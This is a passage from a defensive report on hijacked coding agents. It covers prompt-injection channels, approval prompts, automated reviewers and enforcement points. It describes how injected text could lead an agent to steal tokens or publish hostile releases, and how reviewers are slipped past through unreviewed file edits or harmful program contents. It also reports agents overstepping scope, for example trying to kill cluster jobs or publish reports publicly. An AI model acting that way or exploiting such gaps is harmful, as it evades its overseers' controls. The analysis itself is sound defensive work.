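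| Hostile text arrives in | Action | Data or system | Worst outcome | Can the team reverse it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A bug report | Publishes a release with the stored token | The library's users | An attacker's code runs on their machines | No, since withdrawing the release doesn't clean those machines |
| A web page about the error | Reads files and sends them out | Logins, keys, the release token, the employer's code | An attacker has copies of all of them | Partly, since the team can replace keys but can't recall copied code |
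| A dependency's documentation | Installs and runs a program | The laptop | The program keeps running after the session | Mostly, by rebuilding the laptop, if someone notices |
| A comment on an old issue | Writes to the main branch | The library's code | The next release contains hostile code | Yes, until the release goes out |
| Test output that repeats the reporter's file | Opens a pull request | The build server and the reviewers' machines | They run hostile code with their own access | Only if someone catches it before it runs |
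| A colleague's ticket that quotes a user | Posts a public comment | The project's users and anything private the agent has read | Private text becomes public, or users follow false advice | Partly, since some people may have read it |

All the text goes into one prompt, so any of the seven channels could lead to any of the six actions. If the team closes one channel, the agent can still cause every outcome through the others. If the team takes away the release token, and the agent has no other way to publish, the first outcome is no longer possible through any channel. A team therefore usually gains more by limiting actions than by limiting inputs.

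A hijacked agent that can open pull requests may get its code run on other machines before anyone accepts the change, so a threat model that covers only the agent's machine is incomplete. Teams often overlook this because a pull request looks like a mere proposal. Many projects automatically run tests on a proposed change before anyone reads it, and a reviewer may download the branch to try it, which runs the agent's code with the reviewer's access. The effect can also outlast the pull request. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* warns that untrusted content can get into build artifacts through shared caches, and advises teams to turn off caching in the jobs that publish releases.

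### Ranking by damage and reversibility

Likelihood is less useful than damage for ranking the rows of this table, because every row begins with the same event, the hijacking of the agent. If *p* is the chance of a hijack and *D* is the damage from one outcome, the expected loss from an attacker who aims for that outcome is *p* × *D*. Since *p* is roughly the same for every row, it does not change their order. An honest mistake could cause any of these outcomes, but an attacker will tend to choose the most valuable one. Some outcomes need more steps and are somewhat less likely, but this is a weak reason to rank a severe one low. The value of *p* still matters when the team decides how much to spend on controls overall.

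Reversibility depends on whether the team can restore what it had and how soon it notices the problem. OpenAI's guide tells teams to look for outcomes that are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect afterwards. It also notes that reading data may change nothing in a system, but disclosure can't always be undone. A hostile commit on the main branch is easy to revert on the day it appears, but if the team notices it only after the next release, it is about as bad as a hostile release.

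For the bug-report agent, publishing a release ranks as the most serious harm. Stealing credentials ranks equally, because a thief who has the release token can publish from another machine, where no control on the agent applies. In general, stealing a credential is as serious as the worst thing the credential permits. Leaking the private code comes next, since the team cannot undo the leak. Posting a misleading comment is probably the least serious, unless the comment contains private text.

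### Choosing what to cut

A good cut removes a severe outcome and leaves the agent nearly as useful. For the bug-report agent, the untrusted input is the hardest element to give up, because strangers write most public bug reports. GitHub's system can hide content from untrusted authors, and GitHub's *Example* for open-source maintainers recommends this because anyone can open an issue, but a strict filter would hide much of what the agent is supposed to read.

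*L3M* (2026), which describes a harness for agents, offers a partial way around this. Its main agent never sees the report. A separate agent without file or network access reads it and answers one question, such as whether the report describes a fault in the parser. A program then reduces the answer to "yes", "no" or "unclear" and passes only that word to the main agent. A hostile report can still hijack the separate agent and produce the wrong word, but it can do nothing else. This works very well for sorting reports but is much less useful for fixing the faults, because the agent that writes the patch needs the error message and the steps to reproduce the problem.

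Access to the private data and the release token is much easier to remove. The library's code is public, and fixing a bug doesn't require the employer's code, the server keys or the right to publish. The agent needs network access to fetch dependencies and open its pull request, but it doesn't need to contact arbitrary addresses. The team should therefore start by taking the agent off the maintainer's account and limiting which addresses it can reach. A line in the prompt that forbids publishing doesn't remove the agent's ability to publish, because a hijacked agent may ignore it.

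The team should then review the table again, and repeat the review whenever the agent's tools change. OpenAI notes that a read-only connector may gain write access after an update.

A hijacked agent can still open a pull request, because removing that ability would make the agent useless. OpenAI's guide describes nearly the same case. A coding agent is allowed to fix a parser bug and open a draft pull request but not to merge it, and the repository contains text instructing it to install an unapproved dependency and switch off a security test. Repository rules block both changes. The agent may still propose some other harmful change, but it cannot put that change into production itself, so the outcome depends on the person who reviews it.

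## Approval prompts and what a human click establishes

Before the agent runs a command or edits a file, the harness pauses and shows an approval prompt, a dialog where a person allows or refuses that one action. That person reviews in worse conditions than a colleague reading the bug-report agent's pull request, who sees a finished change and can spend an afternoon on it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such prompts in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined.

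A click on "allow" establishes only that somebody did not object to what the dialog showed. It works as a control on a hijacked agent if five conditions hold:

1. The prompt appears before the action has any effect.
2. It shows the action that will really happen.
3. The person can understand what the action would do.
4. Prompts are rare enough that the person reads them.
5. The person can refuse at a tolerable cost.

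The first two depend mostly on how well the vendor built the harness. The other three depend more on people, and ordinary per-command prompts do badly on them.

### Prompts that came late or named the wrong file

In July 2026 the security company Wiz published *GhostApproval*, a study of six coding assistants. It reports that dialogs in several of them named a different file from the one the tool then wrote, and that some edits took effect before the person could refuse. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* adds that there was no evidence of real attacks using the flaw.

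Google, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Cursor released fixes in May and June, before Wiz published. Augment and Windsurf had acknowledged the reports but had not announced a fix. Anthropic rejected the report as outside its threat model because the user had said they trusted the directory before the session began and had then approved the edit. It later told Wiz that a warning about such files had shipped on 5 February, nine days before Wiz reported the problem. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's account, which lists the finding against a later version of Claude Code than the version Anthropic described. Current versions do show the warning.

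Anthropic's reply has some merit, because no harness can protect people from every hostile project they choose to open, and the user is often the only one who knows where a project came from. But people decide whether to trust a directory before they have looked through it, and the maintainer of an open-source library will always trust her own directory, even though strangers have contributed to it. Her click on a dialog also cannot be consent to a write that the dialog did not name. AWS took a stricter view of a related flaw in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), classing it as a vulnerability even though it affected only users who had agreed to trust the project when prompted.

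### What an accurate prompt can leave out

A person can see the exact command in an approval prompt and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and counted uninformative approval as a contributing problem in 31 of them, because the prompts showed commands but not their effects on the user's files. A short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. The same is true when the bug-report agent asks to run the library's tests, because the agent may have just rewritten them.

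The approval prompt may also omit the history that makes an action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The tool, recipient and file name are acceptable, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices.

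### How often people read what they approve

Anthropic has published figures on how people use permission prompts in Claude Code. Users approve 97% of them. About 62% of users have run the tool in bypass mode, which skips permission checks, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. About half of active command-line users have written a standing rule that allows certain shell commands, and many of those rules are broad enough to permit nearly anything. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which explains that they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

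The 97% approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because a careful reader would approve just as many prompts if fewer than 3% were questionable. The rejection rate for plans is more informative. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for a whole task, so they are willing to refuse when they have an opinion about what they are reading. However, they probably reject most of those plans because they dislike the approach, so the figure does not show that they would recognise a hostile one.

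Developers' own accounts suggest that many prompts go unread. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are in surveys, so the true share who read requests carefully is likely to be lower.

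Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. The share was only slightly lower among developers who carefully review most or all of the code their agents write (61%, against 67% for the rest), and the difference could easily be due to chance. The actions most often approved this way were access to the internet and connected tools (36%), which an attacker would also use to send out stolen data.

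Telling people about the danger may not help much either. In the same survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, since other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

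### A planted dangerous command

In a study published in August 2026, Anthropic tested whether people notice a bad permission request. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

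Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. An automated reviewer blocked far more of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, barely above the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different people, but it suggests that testers who had clicked through 50 prompts gave the dangerous command hardly more attention than any other.

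Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Anthropic does not report how many testers were in each group or whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it was not, the late group may have contained more people who click quickly, since they reach 50 prompts sooner.

Habituation, the tendency to stop noticing something that keeps recurring, is still the more likely explanation, because researchers had found it long before coding agents existed. Hossain and colleagues cite 2010 work by Böhme and Köpsell, who found that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Salerno and colleagues cite similar research showing that people paid less attention to security warnings after repeated exposure.

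### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

Sampling error is a minor concern, since 1,053 testers give a 95% interval of roughly 11.5 to 15.7%. A bigger concern is that the testers may not have behaved as developers do at work.

The testers were hired to complete a coding task in someone else's test environment, so they had little reason to refuse a command that would destroy nothing they cared about. Developers working on their own projects would probably refuse more often. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, although not which behaviour the study measured. This might have made them more careful, or it might have led them to assume that the organisers had made everything safe.

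Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the study on 7 August and a week later began making automated review the default for new sessions on several plans. Willison recalls that a member of Anthropic's staff had publicly announced the conclusion the month before, saying that automated review was far safer than the average human reviewer for the main risks. Evidence from people with no product to launch is therefore more valuable, though none of this makes the count of 143 wrong.

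Two independent experiments found considerably higher refusal rates. In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 34 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant and approved or refused each of its 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's bank transactions, went beyond the assigned task, and participants refused about 60% of the requests for those seven. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action refused 45% of unsafe requests.

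Both experiments gave people conditions that developers rarely get. Sessions were short, and Yan's prompts described each action in plain language. Bad requests made up half of the total in one experiment and over a third in the other, and people who keep meeting bad requests learn to look for them. Anthropic's design, with one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, is more like an attack on a real project, but its testers had no stake in the outcome. Developers at work may therefore refuse well over 13.6% of harmful requests. Even a 60% refusal rate would let four in ten through, though, and an attacker who is refused can try again with another bug report.

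### The cost of saying no

Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who complained that clicking something every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster". Another often approved requests without much thought because of the rush to deliver. Refusing is more disruptive than approving, because the agent stops or changes course and the developer may have to explain what to do instead.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user wanted to prevent. A third interviewee turned down several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Agents often work around obstacles, and users usually like this, but someone who refuses to let an agent read a password file may mean that it should not obtain the password at all. Salerno and colleagues suggest that harnesses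 let people say whether a refusal applies only to the requested action or also to its goal.

Standing rules could make refusal easier, since a person who decides once that the agent may never delete anything does not have to refuse each deletion. Yan tested this with 35 further participants, who set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still left most decisions until the agent made a request. They then saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were shown, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action separately. The comparison is imperfect, because only people who had chosen "ask" saw these prompts and Yan did not assign everyone in this group at random. Still, it suggests that showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them read more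 carefully.

### Redesigning the prompt

Wang and colleagues argue that vendors should redesign approval rather than abandon it, mainly because an agent's instructions never contain everything the user wants. Some decisions therefore depend on facts that only the user knows and that a better model cannot supply. They add that an attacker who can mislead the agent may also be able to mislead a model that checks it. They cite the precedent of browser warnings about insecure websites, which most people once ignored. By their account, people's behaviour improved dramatically after researchers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic.

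Wang and colleagues also treat the popularity of human approval among vendors as evidence that it works. This argument is weak, because vendors may choose prompts because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the user. The argument about missing facts is much better, but it supports asking people what they want and gives no reason to think they are good at judging shell commands.

There is some experimental support for redesign. Besides the conventional prompt, Hossain and colleagues tried three others, each on 20 volunteers:

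| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

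Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last version, for instance, told them that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoices and was about to send it to the auditor. Its advantage over the plain log was uncertain, with an adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points and a 95% interval that includes zero. The statement also has to be correct, and in practice it would be written by a monitor that keeps its own record of the agent's actions and ignores the agent's account of them. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of violations, and the rest would have reached the reviewer without a proper warning.

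Even the best version let through almost a quarter of unsafe requests and took 33 seconds per decision. At that pace, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, so a developer would have time to use it for only a few actions a day.

Asking for approval less often can be safer, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues by treating a reviewer's attention as a limited budget. For a rough estimate based on Anthropic's figures, suppose a person catches 17% of dangerous commands when prompts are few and 5% after answering 50. If the harness asks about every command, the person catches only 5% of the dangerous ones late in a long session. If it asks only about a short list of risky commands, the person still catches 17% of the dangerous commands on that list. The short list therefore works better as long as it covers more than about 30% of all dangerous commands (5 ÷ 17). Both catch rates are too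 low to depend on, whichever list the team uses.

### Where a person's approval is most useful

Approval prompts are best kept for the few decisions that a person can easily understand and where a mistake would do serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as "already showing strain" and lists alternatives, including reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions.

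A plan suits human review because it comes once per task and describes what the agent intends to do in terms the user can judge. The maintainer may not be able to tell whether a long shell command is safe, but she can tell that fixing a date parser should not require a new dependency or a change to the release settings. However, the agent has already read the bug report when it writes the plan, so an attacker may have influenced the plan. A hijacked agent can also depart from the plan after she approves it, unless a separate control restricts it to what she approved.

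Irreversible actions should require a separate decision. Salerno and colleagues report that users already consider whether they could undo an action, and suggest that prompts state whether a rollback is possible. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends letting read-only operations proceed, asking one reviewer about low-risk writes, and requiring stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Fixed rules should assign actions to these categories, because a model that reads the same hostile text as the agent might mark a dangerous request as low-risk. Anthropic strongly supports automated review but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

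For the bug-report agent, the clearest case is publishing a release. A second maintainer should approve it through a channel that the agent cannot write to, such as a release service that she opens with her own login on her own machine. If the agent's account could also approve releases, the agent could approve the release itself. AWS describes a similar arrangement, in which a separate application holds the credentials needed to resume the work, and the action is normally blocked if nobody answers the request in time. AWS would also show the reviewer the agent's reasoning, but this may be misleading if the agent has been hijacked. The release service should therefore show its own record of what has changed since the last version and clearly label the agent's explanation as coming from the agent.

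The second maintainer should also have no stake in the release going out. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends separating the person who approves from anyone who benefits from the approval. It also suggests planting known errors to check whether reviewers still notice them, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers. Every few weeks, a team could queue a fake release request that has an obvious fault and publishes nothing if approved. If the reviewer approves it, the team can retrain them or temporarily give the job to someone else before a real faulty request arrives.

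## Automated reviewers, alone and combined with a human prompt

A person can't review each of the bug-report agent's hundreds of routine commands as carefully as a release. Vendors now let an automated reviewer decide whether to approve most of them. Auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex both stop many harmful actions that people would have approved, but an attacker can still influence the evidence these reviewers use.

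### How auto mode reaches a decision

Many of the agent's actions never reach the reviewer, which is a classifier. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the harness first applies the user's rules, which allow particular commands, block them or require the user's approval. It then allows read-only actions and edits to project files, except for protected files such as shell start-up scripts and the harness's settings. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier.

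The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instruction file, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue for a bad action, and the tool output because it can contain hostile text. For the bug-report agent, the classifier would get the maintainer's request and the command the agent is trying to run, but not the bug report. In Anthropic's tests, adding the missing material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. But without it, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

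The classifier Anthropic described in March 2026 works in two stages. A fast first pass gives only a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again with step-by-step reasoning and may allow the action. The second pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of those misses have to be accepted to keep the product usable, because a reviewer that blocked one ordinary action in twelve would be very tiresome to work with.

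Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets to an outside party. A user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This "hard deny" still depends on a model recognising the action, whereas the harness matches a deny rule in the settings against the command without using the classifier. The classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so they can disappear when the harness summarises old messages. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who needs a guarantee.

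A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them. If the probe flags a possible injection, it adds a warning, and the agent reads the flagged text along with the warning.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user for approval. An unattended agent on a server usually has nobody to ask. The March design ended such a run at the threshold, but according to the current documentation, the agent keeps working without running the blocked action. A team that runs its agent overnight therefore can't rely on repeated blocks to stop it.

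### How Codex's Auto-review differs

With auto-review, the agent can do whatever the sandbox permits without review. The automated reviewer considers only requests to go beyond the sandbox and calls to connected services that need approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a "reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because a person would otherwise have reviewed the same requests.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
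| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions that skip review | Read-only actions and most edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox and the user's rules already allow |
| Tool output | Hidden from the classifier | Included in the reviewer's transcript |
| The agent's own words | Hidden | Visible updates included, private reasoning hidden |
| After repeated denials | Returns to approval prompts after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Ends the current turn after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |

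OpenAI's reviewer sees tool output and can run read-only checks of its own. This lets it check where a value came from, but an attacker's text may reach it directly. Anthropic's classifier doesn't see tool output, which avoids that exposure but leaves it with less information to work with. Auto mode did better in the Trajectory Labs test, but the test can't show which choice is right because the two products also run different models.

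Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the workload at OpenAI with a sample of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases, which covered running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data to outsiders. When Trębacz and colleagues added destructive deletions and data tampering, the prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2%. They attribute most of the drop to the reviewer rating the added cases as too minor to block.

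### Evidence that reviewers catch more than people do

In Anthropic's study, professional testers refused 13.6% of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Its block rate also stayed flat as sessions went on. Doubts about how hard the testers were trying cannot explain the whole gap, because even a developer who refused 60% of dangerous commands, as the volunteers in Yan's experiment did with out-of-task requests, would be well behind auto mode. However, the planted commands were "clearly dangerous", and Willison pointed out that 11% of them would still have run.

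Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

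This comparison is weaker than it looks, because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic does not give the number flagged in each mode. If the safety systems flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, for example, the reported shares would mean about six seriously harmful sessions per 10,000 under manual approval and seven under auto mode. Users also chose their own mode, and people who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems. The result is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but differences in flagging rates or in users' work could also explain it.

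A two-week pilot by Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, provides some evidence about deliberate attacks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those the classifier missed. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. On a second set that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had missed before and newly missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

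The second set matters most here because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to it. But Anthropic does not describe anyone revising the attacks against the improved classifier, and that kind of testing broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues examined. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were built to find failures.

### Requests that leave the scope unclear

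An early version of auto mode did much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about running and maintaining software systems. In each prompt the user's aim is clear, but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk is not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 73.8 to 87.4%).

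Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits to files inside the project. When the expected command was unavailable, agents often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the system's state. On tasks that involved cleaning up old files and other leftovers, the miss rate was 92.9%. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

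Ji and colleagues say their figure reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. That seems fair, since they deliberately chose ambiguous requests and most requests are clearer. But their prompts target a weakness that Anthropic had already found. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had consented to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

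The 81% figure describes the product as of April 2026. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and written many more specific rules, including one against deleting anything whose location the classifier can't determine. It also added a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier. Most edits inside the project still skip review, so these changes don't fully close the gap in coverage. Anthropic lets those edits skip review because people can inspect them later through version control. This works for source code but helps little when an edited file has already changed a running system.

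### Adding a person to the reviewer

It would be natural to use both checks and let either one stop an action. Anthropic reported enough about the 1,053 commands to work out what that would have achieved:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the human prompt together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. Adding the human prompt therefore gains about half a percentage point and brings back the interruptions that the automated reviewer was meant to remove.

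The gain is so small partly because people refused few commands overall, and partly because they refused an even smaller share of those the reviewer missed. They refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or 5%, compared with 13.6% overall. If the two checks had failed independently, people would have refused about 16 of the 116, and the two checks together would have stopped 90.5%. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance if each command were a separate case. A likely explanation is that a command that looks harmless to a model also looks harmless to a person reading the same text. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, and if a few of them account for most of the misses, the 5% is weak evidence about commands in general.

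These figures compare two checks that ran separately, and people might behave differently if the checks ran one after the other. They might look at a command less carefully if they know a reviewer has already passed it, or more carefully if they see only a few prompts a day. The commands were also fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts would look for actions that both checks accept, so the pair's 89.6% is not an estimate of how well it would do against such an attacker.

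The benefit disappears if a person can overrule the reviewer. Suppose everything the reviewer allows runs, and a person makes the final decision on everything it blocks. If people answered as the testers did, only the 137 commands that both refused would be stopped, or 13%. Auto mode partly shares this weakness. It returns to approval prompts after repeated blocks, so the weaker check decides just when the agent keeps attempting actions the reviewer classifies as dangerous. People may be more alert after a series of blocks, but Anthropic has published no figures on this. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but OpenAI's reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse it.

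A team that wants both a classifier and a person to check the same action may have to build that itself. Claude Code lets users write "ask" rules that bring back a prompt for chosen commands. But in Anthropic's documented order, the first matching step decides what happens, and the user's rules come before the classifier, so a command that matches an ask rule seems to go to the person instead of the classifier. Adding such a rule for extra safety could replace an 89% check with a much weaker one.

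People add more when they judge different evidence from the automated reviewer. A maintainer who reads the bug-report agent's finished patch can see that it changes code unrelated to the fault, which may not be apparent from any single command. The 5% figure doesn't measure her chances of catching this, because the testers judged one command at a time.

### Why reviewing a command is not a boundary

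A security boundary has to hold even when an attacker controls one side of it, but an automated reviewer bases its decisions on evidence that the attacker has helped to shape. Codex's reviewer may read the attacker's text in tool output. Auto mode's classifier doesn't read that text, but it does read the actions of an agent that has read it.

A user's request can also make a hostile action look authorised. If a maintainer asks the agent to reproduce the fault in a stranger's bug report, she has in effect asked it to follow the stranger's steps. A classifier that compares the agent's commands with her request may treat a hostile step as authorised.

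Hiding the report protects the classifier from text that addresses it directly, but doesn't help the classifier judge whether the steps in the report are safe. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's testers found cases where Auto-review could be misled into approving commands, and they do not expect reviewers of this kind to provide guarantees. In AI Now Institute's July 2026 demonstration, existing safeguards in agents from Anthropic and OpenAI failed to stop an attack. The institute did not name the permission mode, so the demonstration is only indirect evidence about reviewers.

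A reviewer may be unable to tell what a command will do even when nobody has misled it. Willison bases his doubts about malicious third-party packages on an example in which a package's instructions call for an ordinary-looking helper program before the tests, and the helper steals data. The default rules block some cases of downloading and running code. But they let the agent install dependencies that the project already declares, because developers do this constantly, even though a package's name does not show whether its author is honest.

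Mozilla's security researchers raised the same problem in June 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents*, they showed that a project with no malicious code could still compromise a developer's machine, because the harmful part arrived only when a program ran. They recommend that agents show what a command will execute, not only its text.

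Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much difference this makes. They built 102 tasks in which a program that the user had asked for would also delete or overwrite a protected file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and the same command, so only the program's contents differed. They then gave one approver model different kinds of evidence:

| What the approver had | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
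| --- | --- | --- |
| The full conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Those, plus the model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Those, plus the effects observed in a trial run | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Caper runs each command in a container with no network access, reports what changed to the approver, and restores the earlier state if the approver refuses. The approver could usually distinguish harmful cases from their harmless counterparts when it had these reports. Without them, it prevented harm mainly by treating everything as suspicious, and it also blocked most of the harmless cases.

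In Claude Code, replacing auto mode's classifier with Caper cut the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 62.7% to 6.9%. The experiment used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese open-weight model as the agent, so the 62.7% is not a fair measure of the shipped product, but it does show how poorly a transcript review can work when the harm is inside a program. Nobody attacked Caper adaptively, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a program could behave well in the trial run and do damage later. Caper can undo changes inside the container, but it relies on the container to prevent effects outside it, which nobody could undo.

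### What a reviewer is good for

Defenders of automated review can accept these points and still recommend it, because they claim it lowers risk compared with current practice. Many people now approve actions by habit or skip permission checks altogether. Their argument is strongest for honest mistakes, which Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch along with overeager actions. An agent that misunderstands a request does not adapt its actions to get past the reviewer, so a high catch rate on past mistakes should carry over fairly well to future ones.

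Anthropic's examples from its own staff are of this kind. In one, after an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. The classifier blocked both actions. These are selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate, but either action would have been a serious accident.

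A reviewer also makes attacks harder, since an attacker must hijack the agent and then get an action past the reviewer. If these two steps were independent, an attack that hijacks the agent once in a thousand attempts and passes the reviewer 7% of the time would succeed about once in 14,000 attempts. Real attackers would succeed more often because they would choose actions the reviewer is likely to accept. The extra protection is still worth having for many teams, provided they don't use it to justify giving the agent more access.

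Anthropic advises people to check high-stakes production changes themselves. Its own study found that people miss most of the dangerous commands, but an engineer checking a single planned change to a live system has more time and more at stake than a tester on a fiftieth prompt. In *Running auto mode in production*, a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks every tool call by hand. Gusto also passes its agents' calls to outside services through a proxy with its own restrictions, so the classifier is not the only control. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to block the most dangerous commands.

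Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant approval prompts, but concludes that an agent that might attract an attacker is only safe to run in a sandbox. The bug-report agent is one of these. The maintainer should turn on automated review for routine commands and keep the separate human approval for releases. The reviewer makes each harmful path in the threat model less likely but doesn't remove any. If the release token is still on the maintainer's laptop, the team should assume a hijacked agent can use it.

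## Where a control must sit to hold against a hijacked agent

Suppose the maintainer doesn't want the bug-report agent to publish releases. She could say so in the prompt, rely on the automated reviewer to catch an attempt, add a rule to the harness, or have the release service refuse the agent's account. A hijacked agent can get past some of these controls far more easily than others, depending on the enforcement point, the place where the system allows or blocks an action.

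### Four tests for an enforcement point

A control can hold against a hijacked agent if it passes four tests:

1. Hostile text cannot change its decision.
2. It acts on the real operation, not a description of it.
3. No other tool gets around it.
4. It blocks the action when it fails.

Controls that rely on a model often let hostile text influence their decisions. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, point out that using a model to spot attacks or plan the work gives attackers a new target. They poisoned a database to demonstrate an attack on IsolateGPT, which isolates each tool but leaves planning to a central model. A model can still help make the decision if it reads only text the attacker cannot write.

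The text of a command is only a description of what the command does to files. When the bug-report agent asks to run the tests, the harness receives one short line, while the operating system handles every file the tests try to open.

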